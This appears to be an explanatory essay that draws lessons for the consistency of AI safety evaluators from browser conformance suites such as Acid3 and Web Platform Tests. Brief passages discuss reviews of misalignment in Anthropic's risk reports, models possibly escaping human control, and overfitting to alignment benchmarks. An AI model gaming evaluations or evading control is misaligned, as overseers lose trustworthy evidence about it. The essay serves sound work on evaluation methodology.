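# Shared test suites and the consistency of independent AI safety evaluators

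## What conformance suites and AI evaluators do

A conformance suite is a shared set of tests for checking whether any implementation of a specification behaves as specified. Browser makers and programming language designers have used such suites for decades so that a web page works the same way in two browsers and a program gives the same answer under two implementations of a language.

AI safety evaluation has a comparable problem. Several organisations now test the same AI models for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, each with its own software and methods. When two publish different results for the same model, readers cannot easily tell why. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, wrote in August 2025 that without technical standards, assessors can design their studies inconsistently, which makes the results hard to compare.

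### A parser and its tests

A program that reads a line of text and turns it into a list of numbers is a kind of parser. Its specification, the written description of how it must behave, could be one sentence: the input is a line of whole numbers separated by commas, the output is the list of those numbers, and any other input produces an error. An implementation is a program written to fit that description, and there may be dozens. A fixture is a fixed input stored with its agreed expected result, such as the line "3,4" with the list of 3 and 4. A conformance suite is a collection of fixtures, perhaps a few hundred, with a small program that feeds each input to a parser and compares the output with the expected result.

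Suppose two programmers write parsers for comma-separated numbers from a specification that leaves open whether a line may end in a comma. Given the line "3,4,", one programmer treats the last comma as harmless, and her parser returns 3 and 4. The other reasons that a comma must stand between two numbers, and his parser returns an error. Both readings are defensible, and both parsers pass any suite that contains only lines like "3,4". If the suite's maintainers then add a fixture that expects an error for "3,4,", the first programmer changes her parser and the two programs agree. By adding the fixture, the maintainers have gone beyond checking conformance and settled a point that the specification left open.

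Programmers can also settle such points by choosing one existing implementation as the reference implementation and copying whatever it does. Or they can use differential testing, in which they give several implementations the same input and investigate any differences in the outputs, without deciding beforehand which output is right. This would show that the two parsers handle a trailing comma differently as soon as somebody gave both a line that had one.

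### Inside a harness

In AI evaluation, the harness is the closest equivalent to the parser. It is the evaluator's software that sends tasks to a model, collects and scores its outputs, and computes the result. The tasks come from a benchmark, a set of tasks or prompts for testing AI models. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, a study of 57 harnesses, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the benchmark the "what" of an evaluation and the harness the "how", and observe that researchers often conflate the two.

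A safety benchmark might ask how to open a neighbour's front door without a key, which a safe model should decline to answer. A harness processes this question in six steps, and two harnesses can differ at each one.

1. The harness builds the prompt. It wraps the question in other text, such as standing instructions to the model, worked examples or a request for a particular answer format. Two harnesses that start from the same question can therefore send the model different words. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who repeat a developer's tests sometimes find a model surprisingly sensitive to small changes of this kind.
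2. It calls the model. Here the exact model version matters, and so do settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. If the model is to act as an agent, it also needs a scaffold, the software around it that gives it tools and lets it act. Harnesses with different scaffolds are in effect testing different systems. Even with everything held equal, a model may answer differently the second time.
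3. It collects the output. One harness may cut a long answer short where another keeps all of it. If the connection fails, one may try again while the other stores an empty reply.
4. It scores the output. The scorer is the part of a harness that turns an output into a verdict or a number. Some scorers apply fixed rules, such as a search for certain words. Others use a judge, which is a language model employed as a scorer, and judges disagree with one another too.
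5. It aggregates the scores. Imagine ten runs of a task, of which six succeed, two fail and two crash. Count the crashes as failures and the success rate is 60 per cent; leave them out and it is 75 per cent. The reporting rule, the procedure that turns a batch of scored runs into the published figure, has to cover cases like this.
6. It reports the result, with or without a range of uncertainty. The Canadian government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval around that score runs from 74 to 89 per cent. Two evaluators who drew different questions from one pool and got 83 and 87 may have found no difference at all, but a reader who sees only the bare numbers will take them for a disagreement.

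Zhao and colleagues found that only 22.8 per cent of the harnesses they studied quantify uncertainty around scores. They also classified 16,560 problems that users and developers had reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. The largest share, 41.4 per cent, arose where a harness loads the model, the dataset and the judge, and scoring errors made up 8.3 per cent.

Scoring errors may be more common than these counts show, because the counts cover only problems that somebody noticed. Zhao and colleagues point out that scoring errors are easy to miss because a benchmark score is usually an average on a continuous scale, so a software fault may appear only as a small shift in the number. A broken parser fails its fixture outright, but a harness with a broken scorer still reports a plausible percentage, and an evaluator with nothing to compare it against has little reason to look further. It took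 such a comparison to reveal, in 2023, that different harnesses were giving the same model different scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark.

### A common benchmark or a set of evaluator fixtures

In AI evaluation, a "shared suite" can mean either a common benchmark, with which every evaluator asks the model the same questions, or a set of evaluator fixtures, which test the evaluator. A fixture might be a recorded AI transcript stored with the verdict that a correct scorer should give. The evaluator feeds the recording to its own scorer and checks the verdict, so no model needs to run.

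In the example of the neighbour's door, evaluators A and B score an identical reply to the same question. The model replies that it cannot help anyone get into another person's home, but then explains that most front doors have pin tumbler locks, and that locksmiths open them with a pick and a tension wrench, setting one pin at a time. Evaluator A's scorer searches for phrases such as "I can't help", finds one, and records a refusal. Evaluator B's judge is instructed to flag any reply that contains usable information, and it records unsafe help.

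Scorers like these err in a consistent direction, so their errors do not cancel out over many replies. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and the model plainly refuses 75, plainly answers 5 and gives mixed replies of this sort to the other 20. Evaluator A counts the mixed replies as refusals and reports unsafe behaviour in 5 per cent of cases, while Evaluator B counts them as answers and reports 25 per cent. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns of this kind of systematic error when a judge counts refusals, and recommends checking a sample of the verdicts by hand. It also asks evaluators to publish the judge's prompt and model version, which would let readers see why A and B differ but would not make them agree.

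An evaluator fixture containing the lock reply would reveal the difference before either organisation tested a model. Someone would also have to write down the expected verdict, a decision both organisations had so far avoided. If the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model declines, A's verdict is defensible. If it is meant to measure whether a malicious user gets anything useful, B's is closer, although one could argue that a general description of how locks work wouldn't really help a burglar. The trailing comma required the same kind of decision, but here more is at stake and there is less chance that everyone will accept the ruling.

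Fixtures also cannot test every step of the harness. Building a prompt, applying a reporting rule and scoring with fixed rules should each give the same result every time from the same stored input, so a fixture can specify the expected result. This is roughly true of a judge as well. The call to the model has no single expected result because the reply varies, so two evaluators could pass every fixture in a good set and still publish somewhat different figures.

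### Who independent evaluators are

An independent evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI model it did not develop. Some are government institutes and others are non-profits, such as METR, which assesses the risks of the most capable models. Anthropic (2026) explains in *An update on independent evaluators* that it cannot publish everything relevant to the safety of its models, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. So it lets evaluators see the material and has them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about the risks. It asks that they have expertise in testing such models and hold no equity in the company. In October 2026 it began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees.

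The public often has to rely on an evaluator's account of things it cannot inspect, which is a good reason to want evaluators to be consistent. How much consistency is desirable depends on the evaluator's role. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of outside assessment. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or examining how it drew conclusions from the results. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with methods the assessor chooses. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks.

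An assessor reruns a developer's tests to see whether the results agree. The Forum gives the example of a developer whose model falls just below a threshold for dangerous capability in autonomous AI research. A few percentage points could change the decision, so an assessor who gets a different figure needs to know whether the difference comes from the model, chance or an error in someone's harness. Evaluator fixtures would narrow down the cause. The assessor also needs the original prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model, which the Forum concedes are often difficult to obtain.

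An assessment by independent methods is useful because it does not repeat the developer's choices. If two evaluators study the same question with different methods and reach the same answer, the evidence is stronger than if both had used one method, because a flaw in the first method is less likely to be present in the second. A suite that pushed every evaluator towards one benchmark, one scaffold and one judge would remove this advantage, and the matching numbers they published would contain the same mistakes. Evaluators can usefully share more modest tests, which check that a scorer does what its owner describes and that the reporting rule handles a crash as described in the methods section.

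### Judgement about evidence

Much of evaluators' work produces no score. In October 2026, for example, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report that concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in eight numbered claims. The third is that severe misalignment that is pervasive in a model and unknown to the company is "very unlikely". The report gives four lines of support for this claim, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. In its headings, Anthropic rates two of these as showing that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two as showing that it is "somewhat unlikely". Whether four moderate reasons add up to a strong one depends on how independent they are of each other, which no test harness computes.

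Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because the safeguards or the alignment training had worked. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

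A fixture for this judgement would have a long report as its input and something like "agrees, for other reasons, with low confidence in the method" as its expected result. A second competent evaluator could read the same report and trust the safeguards more, or the limits on capability less, without making an error that a test could catch. METR's later work on Anthropic shows how fine these differences can be. The reviewers in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Much of the confidential evidence they saw had "multiple plausible interpretations", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

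Part of this kind of review is mechanical. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier risk report from February, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer in a survey about use of its model. A test fixture for the reporting rule would catch that error, but it would not address METR's more serious objections that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor.

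*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposes another remedy for the part that remains judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify cleanly. Cotra therefore recommends that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own view and see which evaluators are competent. Publication would let others see where two evaluators differ and why, though it would not make them agree. It also depends on the developer's consent. In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

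### Agreement, replacement and gaming

Shared tests can therefore cover only part of an evaluator's work. How useful they are for that part depends on the answers to three questions, and the experience of browser makers and programming language authors is relevant to each.

A shared suite ensures agreement only on the inputs it tests. Once the fixture for "3,4," exists, the two parsers agree about that line, but they may still disagree about lines that no fixture covers, such as one with a minus sign or a number forty digits long. Parsers with high pass rates can therefore still disagree often in use.

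A test suite can gradually replace the written specification. After enough rulings like the one on the trailing comma, a programmer with a doubtful case will look at the tests first and may never open the specification. This can be sensible as long as the maintainers know they are making rules. AI evaluators would be closer to this situation from the start than browser makers were, because many of the things they measure have no agreed specification, and whoever wrote the test fixtures would be writing one.

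Those being tested can game a suite or overfit to it. A dishonest programmer could write a parser that recognises the suite's inputs and returns stored answers, and an honest one under pressure may fix only the faults the suite catches. The usual defence is a hidden set of test items, withheld from those being tested. In AI evaluation, both developers and evaluators can overfit. Developers may train a model on a published benchmark, by accident or otherwise, and Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether good results on alignment benchmarks reflect anything more than such training. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends keeping some test items back, but adds that only withholding a large proportion would cut the risk substantially, since developers can generate new training material from whatever is public. Evaluators could tune a scorer until it passes every published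 fixture without learning how it handles new borderline replies.

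## The Acid3 browser test and teaching to the test

Acid3 was a web page that tested the browser displaying it and showed a score out of 100. The Web Standards Project, a campaign to get browser makers to follow common standards, published it on 3 March 2008. Its main author was Ian Hickson, who worked at Google and had also written Acid2, a 2005 page that a correct browser displayed as a smiling face. Acid2 tested features that web designers had been requesting, according to The Web Standards Project's *Acid2*. Acid3 tested more obscure features, and browser makers publicly raced one another to score 100.

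### How the test worked

The page ran 100 subtests, short JavaScript programs that each tested some behaviour and returned pass or fail. The Web Standards Project's *Acid3 Browser Test* lists 19 specifications they covered, including several parts of the Document Object Model (DOM), through which a program reads and alters a page, and SVG, a format for drawings made up of shapes. Many subtests contained a series of checks, and a browser that failed one check lost the point, so low scores made browsers look worse than they were. WebKit's *The Acid 3 Test*, a post by the developers of the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, compares the scoring to sitting 100 exams in which only an A+ earns any credit.

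A browser could also score 100 and still fail. Gunther (2008) explained in *Acid3 receptions and misconceptions and do we have a winner?* that the finished page had to match a reference rendering, and the animation had to run smoothly, with no subtest taking too long. No browser could produce that rendering when The Web Standards Project (2008) launched the test, so the reference showed what the specifications implied rather than what any existing program did. A minor part of the test concerned the small icon that a browser shows beside a page's address, and Gunther pointed out that a browser could pass this part by not supporting such icons at all. A safety benchmark that counts refusals has the same weakness if it includes no harmless questions, because a model that refuses everything gets full marks.

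Hickson and his contributors had rules for choosing the subtests. Two months before the launch, van Kesteren (2008) wrote in *Acid3* that each test had to be justified by a standard from 2004 or earlier. Baron (2008) reports in *Teaching to the test* that each test also had to fail in either Firefox or Safari. Accounts of this second rule differ. A reader commenting on van Kesteren's post added Opera, and Mike Shaver (2008) of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, wrote that Hickson had looked for tests that failed in all three browsers. None of these writers mentions Internet Explorer, then the most widely used browser.

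The rule biases any comparison between a browser on the list and one that isn't. Suppose Firefox and Safari each handle 90 per cent of the standards, Internet Explorer handles 60 per cent, and their failures are unrelated. At least one of Firefox and Safari then fails 19 per cent of the possible tests, and only those tests can go into Acid3. Firefox and Safari each pass 9 out of every 19 of them, or 47 per cent, while Internet Explorer still passes 60 per cent and comes first. Internet Explorer actually did very badly on Acid3, despite a rule that favoured it. An AI benchmark made up only of questions that one company's model got wrong would be biased against that model in the same way.

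Hickson chose neglected features on purpose. In an exchange that Sayre (2008) quotes, he said that Acid3 tested one specification because very little web content relied on it, and that he wanted browsers to become consistent enough for people to start using it. Shaver objected that the tests should depend on how good the web would be if every browser passed, not on how much each browser had to improve. Both were arguing about how to improve browsers, and neither argument makes the score a fair ranking of them. Baron doubted that anyone could construct a fair ranking, since somebody has to decide which standards count and how much.

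### Scores before and after the questions were known

Baron, who worked on Firefox, thought it was more useful to know how browsers scored before their makers had seen the test than afterwards, because the earlier scores better reflect what each team does when nobody is checking. The earliest sign he could find of anyone pointing out an Acid3 failure to browser developers was a WebKit bug report of 22 April 2007, so he looked at browsers from about that date. Firefox 2 scored 52 or 53, Opera 9.20 scored 46, Safari 3 scored 39 and Internet Explorer 7 scored 12. Safari 3 came out slightly later, and Baron took its score from Hickson because old versions of Safari are hard to install.

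Less than a year later, Firefox had dropped from first place to third. WebKit's development build reached 90 within days of Acid3's launch, and on 26 March 2008 Opera and WebKit both announced scores of 100. Readers who posted scores under the launch announcement recorded 67 for a test build of Firefox 3 on the first day and 71 a month later.

Part of the jump comes from comparing released browsers with development builds. Safari 3.1, the public release in March 2008, scored about 75 according to the same readers. Mozilla was also about to release Firefox 3. *Acid Redux* (Meyer, 2008) quotes Shaver explaining that Mozilla was turning down almost all Acid3 fixes at that stage, for fear of breaking important sites or introducing a security problem. So the gap between Firefox and its rivals was due to release timing as well as a difference in attitude. Meyer noted that people had attacked Microsoft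 for giving much the same explanation for not passing Acid2.

With those reservations, the two sets of scores measure different things. In early 2007 the engineers were working on whatever seemed important to them, so a browser's score from then gives some idea of how it would do on similar questions. The absolute level means little, because Hickson had picked the questions for being hard. By late March 2008 a score showed how many of the 100 subtests a team had worked through, which is useful to a web designer who wants to use one of the tested features but is a poor guide to anything else.

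Subtests 75 and 76, which cover SVG animation, show that an Acid3 score can be a poor guide to a browser's support for a standard. WebKit's *Scenes from an Acid Test* says the developers had incomplete animation code that they had switched off in earlier releases. They expected a lot of work and were surprised that the first few changes were enough to pass both subtests. They did not think the code was fit for a major public release. Meyer put its pass rate on dedicated SVG animation tests at about 2 per cent. According to Gunther, Opera was the only browser to support more than 90 per cent of the general SVG test suite. The percentages come from different suites and are not directly comparable, but the two engines clearly had very different support for SVG, even though both scored 100 on Acid3.

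An AI evaluator can make Baron's comparison by testing models that developers finished before a benchmark came out. A hidden test set is meant to preserve that condition for later models. The evaluator would still need to ask how the questions were selected, since the selection also biased Baron's early scores.

### The dispute over SVG fonts

By the time Mozilla was preparing Firefox 4, the browser scored 97 out of 100 on Acid3. The three missing points were all for SVG fonts, whose letters are drawn in the SVG image format. Mozilla had decided not to pursue them.

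*Mythbusting* (Limi, 2011) published the reasons, which came from the Mozilla engineer Boris Zbarsky. Opera and WebKit had implemented a small subset of the feature, "basically just enough to pass Acid3", as Zbarsky put it. He saw no benefit in that subset for users or web designers, because Firefox could already download ordinary fonts. The designers of the full feature had not planned for browsers that also display HTML, the language of ordinary web pages. An SVG drawing can contain an entire web page, and the specification did not properly define what should happen when a letter contained one. Zbarsky added that the SVG working group had decided to move fonts into a separate specification that might need serious work.

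In September 2011, Firefox 4's Acid3 score rose from 97 to 100 without any change to the browser, because Hickson and Håkon Wium Lie had disabled the parts of the test that covered features likely to change, including SVG fonts and SVG animation. *Acid3 2011 Update* (van Kesteren, 2011) reproduces a statement in which Hickson said he wanted the specifications to change in whatever way was best for the web, without having to fit "what Acid3 tested". He acknowledged that some browsers would gain points as a result, and that some would now pass in full.

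Some people opposed changing the test. On the SVG mailing list, Dailey argued that dropping the hard parts because browser makers disliked them would weaken the credibility of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the standard. At about this time, the working group resolved to make a small version of SVG fonts mandatory in the next edition. Robert O'Callahan of Mozilla replied in *Future plans for SVG Fonts and SVG (SMIL) Animation in browsers* that he had only given up trying to block this decision, and that Mozilla would not necessarily implement the fonts.

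Mozilla had a good case against building a subset just to gain three points. But readers who saw only the score of 97 could not tell whether Mozilla had deliberately refused or had failed, and when they saw 100 a few months later, they might have thought that Firefox had improved. Anyone who publishes a score from a shared suite, including an AI evaluator, should therefore also publish the version of the suite and the items that failed.

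### Bugs that the race fixed

WebKit's developers did more than Zbarsky describes. Subtest 79, the last one they passed, set a line of text in an SVG font and checked the position of each character. To pass it, they had to fix six bugs. For example, their code measured text one character at a time, so it got the width wrong wherever a font used a single shape for a pair of letters such as "fi". It also chose the longest matching shape where the standard required the first. The last fix was to kerning, the adjustment of space between particular pairs of letters. The developers implemented the standard's full kerning rules, although they could have passed with less. They also wrote an automated test for every fix so that the bug would not return.

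While working on kerning, WebKit's developers found a mistake in Acid3 itself. The subtest identified a pair of letters in a form that the SVG standard does not allow and required the browser to apply the kerning anyway. They announced that day that nobody could have passed the subtest without violating the standard. Opera had scored 100 a few hours earlier, so its score depended on incorrect behaviour. Hickson corrected the subtest at once. Opera's developers had presumably made their browser do what the test required, and only a team that went back to the specification noticed the problem.

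Browser developers had already persuaded Hickson to change another subtest, which covered what happens when a program simulates a mouse click. No standard specified the details, but all browsers handled them the same way. WebKit reported that the behavior Acid3 required would have broken some existing pages. After Hickson changed the subtest, WebKit's score rose to 93 with no new code.

Much of the other work was useful in ordinary browsing. WebKit's developers added the remaining CSS3 selectors, the patterns a style sheet uses to pick out parts of a page, with code from another engine, KHTML. They also brought their parser closer to the draft HTML5 standard and fixed objects that failed to update when a program changed the page. WebKit's *Acid3 Range Exception Test Fixed* conceded that some subtests were "crazy edge cases" but said that others covered problems web developers had to work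 around every day. Despite his doubts about the scores, Baron agreed that the fixes had real value, partly because designers can rely on a feature only when every browser has it.

In the same few weeks, the same team did thorough work on SVG text but passed the SVG animation tests with unfinished code. The developers said that the subtests were not equally stringent, which probably explains the difference better than their motives do. They could hardly pass a demanding test without building most of the feature. Meyer's preferred remedy was exhaustive test suites for each specification, which would leave fewer gaps like those that let the unfinished animation code pass.

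### When the standards moved on

Subtest 35 tested the CSS selector ":first-child", which matches an element that is first inside its parent. Acid3 required that the outermost element of a web page not match, because it has no parent. In about 2013 the editors of the CSS standard changed the rule so that it does match. Atkins (2016), one of those editors, explained that the change was necessary for shadow trees, self-contained pieces of a page whose top elements also have no parent element.

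Firefox adopted the new rule in 2016, and its Acid3 score dropped to 99. Bill Gianopoulos reported the lost point to Mozilla in *ACID3 test 35 failing under aurora and nightly*, and Mozilla's developers asked Hickson to update the test. Hickson (2016) was sceptical. He replied that the rule had changed three years earlier and every browser still did the opposite, and asked, "Isn't this a pretty clear sign that this change was wrong?"

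This would have been a good argument if the browser makers had agreed independently. But a Mozilla developer recalled in the bug discussion that Firefox and other browsers had behaved in the newly required way until Acid3 came out, and had changed only to pass it. If that is right, the test had created the consensus that Hickson cited as evidence for it. AI evaluators who shared a set of fixtures would make the same mistake if they took their scorers' agreement as evidence that the expected verdicts were sound.

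Updating the subtest was also awkward. Gianopoulos noted that it would test nothing if it accepted both answers, and that every released browser would fail if it required the new one. He suggested accepting the old answer until a certain date. Chromium's developers, who make the engine behind Google Chrome, edited their own copy of Acid3 to require the opposite result.

A second conflict arose in 2017 over the errors that a browser raises when a program gives an element an invalid name. Browsers turned out to differ in ways that Acid3 did not test, so the editors of the DOM standard simplified the rules, which broke some subtests. Van Kesteren (2017) asked whether to update Acid3 or ignore it. That July, Hickson replied to a further request, saying that the Acid tests were no longer receiving updates. Pieters (2017), of Opera, then proposed moving them to Web Platform Tests, the much larger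 suite that browser makers share. That suite now includes copies of Acid2 and Acid3. Searchfox's *The Acid Tests* notes that they are there for browser makers' convenience and are not a useful guide to compliance. Recent versions of Chrome and Firefox score 97 and 96 on the original page, and a browser could get all 100 points only by breaking the current rule for ":first-child".

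## Web Platform Tests and Apple's 90 per cent rule

Web Platform Tests (WPT), the shared suite that now holds copies of Acid2 and Acid3, has more than two million subtests. Browser developers write most of them and use them every day to find where their browsers depart from the standards. Since 2024, Apple has also used the suite to decide which rival browser engines it allows on the iPhone.

### Tests from competing companies

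WPT grew out of a set of HTML tests that the W3C maintained in 2010. Each standard then had its own tests, in different formats and places, and some no longer ran. Working groups had often written them to prove that two browsers supported a standard, so that the W3C could approve it, and had not touched them since. Sender (2024) recalls in *WPT* that all of SVG 1.1 had only 200 tests. Sender works at Bocoup, which built much of the infrastructure for running WPT.

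Opera had a particular reason to want a common suite. Few web developers tested their pages in Opera because its market share was small. Opera's engineers therefore sometimes changed the browser's behaviour to match Internet Explorer, while Microsoft was changing Internet Explorer to match other browsers. With a shared suite, both companies could work towards the same behaviour.

A typical WPT test is a small web page with a script that checks how the browser behaves. A page may contain one check or thousands, and each check counts as a subtest. Every participating browser maker keeps a copy of the tests alongside its own code, and software syncs changes between that copy and the shared suite. According to Chromium's *web-platform-tests*, for example, a Chromium engineer who builds a feature adds tests to the local copy, and a program sends them to the shared suite within 24 hours. Another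 program regularly imports tests that others have added to the suite. If Chromium fails a new one, the program reports a bug to the team responsible, and the developers normally keep the test and mark it as failing.

Contributing is therefore easy. The engineers would have needed tests for their own browser anyway and do not have to persuade a competitor first. Anyone who can approve changes to Chromium's code can approve changes to its copy of WPT. Those changes enter the shared suite without further review, although engineers elsewhere can object afterwards.

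The written standard is supposed to decide who is right. Chromium's engineers may test only what a specification requires, and they often have to get the specification changed before they can test an unclear point. They can label a test as tentative while the standard is unsettled, and they keep tests of Chromium-specific behaviour in a separate, unshared directory. Under these rules, anyone wanting a fixture for the trailing comma in "3,4," would first have to get a sentence about trailing commas into the specification.

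Changes to the whole suite or to how the project works go through a request-for-comment process in which the browser teams try to reach consensus. If they cannot, the dispute goes to a core team, whose members join by invitation. The first core team, in 2019, had eight members, including employees of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. No company owns the project, and no contract binds the participants. The project's servers run the tests every couple of hours and publish the results on a public dashboard.

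In December 2024, Sender counted 56,552 tests with 1.8 million subtests. Counts vary with the source. Servo (2023), a project to build a new browser engine, had already reported nearly two million subtests in July 2023. The total is certainly higher now, because in August 2026 a new browser, Ladybird (2026), passed 2,088,677 subtests and still did not pass them all.

### Counting what every browser passes

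When the participants discussed a public dashboard in 2017, some feared a repeat of the Acid tests. If journalists ranked browsers by pass rate, each company would have a reason to contribute only tests that its own browser already passed. The suite would fill with shallow tests, and engineers would learn little from it about where browsers differ.

Sender suggested publishing one figure for all the browsers, based on how much they agree. The simplest version is the share of tests that every browser passes. The following example has three browsers and four tests.

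| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser A | pass | pass | pass | fail | 75% |
| Browser B | pass | pass | fail | pass | 75% |
| Browser C | pass | fail | pass | pass | 75% |

Each browser passes three tests out of four, but only Test 1 passes in all three, so the joint score is 25 per cent. If all three browsers failed Test 4 and passed the rest, their individual pass rates would be unchanged, but the joint score would rise to 75 per cent. Web developers would much prefer this, because they could rely on three features instead of one.

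The joint score also removes the incentive to add self-serving tests. If the maker of Browser A adds ten tests that only Browser A passes, its pass rate rises to 93 per cent and the other two fall to 21 per cent. But the joint score drops from 25 to 7 per cent, so no browser maker looks better by that measure. However, a joint score gives the group an incentive to add tests that every browser already passes, which would raise the score.

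AI evaluators that pooled their fixtures would be in a similar position, since each could submit recorded transcripts that its own scorer already handles well. A joint score would discourage this if it counted only the fixtures on which every scorer gave the expected verdict.

Google liked Sender's idea and paid Bocoup to run the tests regularly and publish the results. Individual pass rates reached the press anyway. In 2021, Slashdot's *Apple's Safari Browser Runs the Risk of Becoming the New Internet Explorer* reported dashboard figures of 94 per cent for Chrome-based browsers, 91 per cent for Firefox and 71 per cent for Safari.

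### The annual Interop selection

In the same year, browser makers began choosing a set of features to work on together. The project started as Compat 2021 and became Interop in 2022 (Willison, 2026, *Launching Interop 2026*). Each autumn the organisers invite proposals from the public. The member companies record their votes and vetoes in a spreadsheet, then meet to agree on a list. A veto presumably lets one company keep a feature out. If so, the Interop score covers only features that no member objected to.

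For 2026, Apple, Google, Igalia, Microsoft and Mozilla considered more than 150 proposals and combined 33 of them into 20 focus areas, according to Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026). To qualify, a feature needs a stable standard and good tests. When an important proposal falls short, the group can set up an investigation into what is missing. The four investigations for 2026 concern accessibility, testing on mobile devices, the image format JPEG XL and the video caption format WebVTT. For example, browser makers are still debating how and when to display a partly loaded JPEG XL picture, so there is no agreed result to test for.

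In the 2025 round, the joint score rose from 25 to 95 over the year. Firefox rose from 46 to 99, Chrome also finished on 99, and Edge and Safari finished on 98. The four browsers' shortfalls add up to 6 points, and the joint score was 5 points short of 100, so the remaining failures were mostly in different tests. Like the later Acid3 scores, these scores are a poor guide to features outside the tests.

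Apple's figures for the same round were slightly different. According to 9to5Mac, Apple said the share of selected tests that passed in every browser rose from 29 per cent at the start to 97 per cent at the end. Apple was referring to experimental versions of the browsers, and Mozilla was probably using released versions. If so, the two organisations used the same tests and scoring rule but published different results because they tested different versions of the browsers.

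Browsers could also score well on the tests and still behave differently from one another. Mozilla noticed this with two features in the 2025 round, CSS anchor positioning (which lets a designer attach one part of a page to another) and the Navigation API (which lets a program control movement between pages). Some relevant tests were missing, and others contradicted the specification. Mozilla says such contradictions usually occur when people write tests to match a particular browser. Jake Archibald, who wrote Mozilla's post, had tried anchor positioning when only Chrome and Safari offered it, and even simple uses gave wildly inconsistent results.

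This is a drawback of making contributions easy. Chromium tells reviewers to check each test against the specification, but if a company's own reviewers miss a mistake, nobody else has to check the test before it enters the shared suite. Mozilla took the problems to the groups that write the standards, although this delayed both features in Firefox. The groups clarified the specifications, and contributors improved the tests. Some of the fixes came too late for the 2025 round, so the features are in the 2026 round as well.

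### Apple's threshold and its denominator

Apple used to require every iPhone browser to use Apple's own engine, WebKit. The EU's Digital Markets Act obliged it to allow others. Apple now requires an alternative engine to pass 90 per cent of WPT and 80 per cent of Test262, the shared suite for JavaScript, to show that it provides "a baseline of web functionality". The engine must meet these thresholds even when just-in-time compilation, a technique for running JavaScript faster, is unavailable. The same percentages apply in Japan from iOS 26.2, under Apple's *Using alternative browser engines in Japan*.

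When Apple first announced the rule, it did not explain what the 90 per cent was a percentage of. Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns for competition between browsers, called the requirement "nonsensical" for this reason. According to the group's *Will Apple ever let browsers and Web Apps compete fairly?*, there was no accepted set of tests to take 90 per cent of. Each browser project switches groups of tests on or off depending on the features it supports, so an engine with very few features could keep a pass rate of 90 per cent.

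An engine that ran 500,000 of two million subtests and passed 450,000 would pass 90 per cent of the subtests it ran but only 22.5 per cent of the suite. The choice of denominator also matters for real engines. In *1.3 Million Subtests*, Kardell celebrated the day Servo passed 1,303,530 subtests, which was 73 per cent of those it was then running but would have been 65 per cent of two million.

Open Web Advocacy also objected that nobody was running WPT on iOS for any browser, including Safari, so Apple might be demanding figures that no one could produce. Chromium's developers say that WPT still lacks robust infrastructure for testing on mobile devices.

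Apple's current wording deals with both objections. Apple's *Using alternative browser engines in the European Union* defines the denominator as the highest number of subtests that any browser on the front page of the WPT dashboard has run, so an engine can no longer improve its percentage by skipping tests. Developers may also run WPT on any operating system it supports, so they can qualify for the iPhone with results from a desktop computer. Apple's *Web Browser Engine Entitlement Addendum for Apps in the EU*, the contract that developers must accept, contained the same definition by October 2024.

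Under the new denominator, a newcomer's percentage depends partly on its competitors. Its score falls whenever somebody adds a test that it fails, and most of the people who add tests work for companies, including Apple, whose browsers are already on the market. The founders had worried only about companies making their own browsers look good. Apple's rule also gave companies an incentive to add tests that would keep a rival out, though there is no sign that anyone has done so.

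Apple can still reject a browser whose engine meets the threshold, because the contract lets it do so "in its sole discretion". The tests are probably not the main obstacle for the established engines. Chrome-based browsers passed 94 per cent of WPT in 2021, yet in mid-2026 Open Web Advocacy's *28 percent faster* described Chromium's engine on iOS as a prototype. Safari passed 71 per cent in 2021, which would have failed the rule Apple introduced in 2024, though Safari has had time to improve since then.

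### Ladybird's score

The threshold matters more to a new engine, such as the one Ladybird's developers are building from scratch with money from sponsors. In its February newsletter, Ladybird (2025) called Apple's 90 per cent "our next target". The browser was then passing 1,773,799 subtests. The October newsletter from Ladybird (2025) announced that it had passed 90 per cent, with 1,964,649 subtests. Another new engine, Flow, which is designed for low-power devices, had already reached 90 per cent in a preview that April, according to Wikipedia's *Flow (web browser)*.

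Most of Ladybird's gain in October came from a change in the suite. The browser passed 111,431 more subtests than a month earlier, but contributors had added 100,751 subtests to WPT, mainly by updating the tests for WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers can run. If Ladybird passed all the new subtests and finished the month just above 90 per cent, it would have been at about 89.5 per cent without them. Ladybird had improved a lot by then, but the new WebAssembly tests may have affected when it reached 90 per cent more than that month's work on the browser did.

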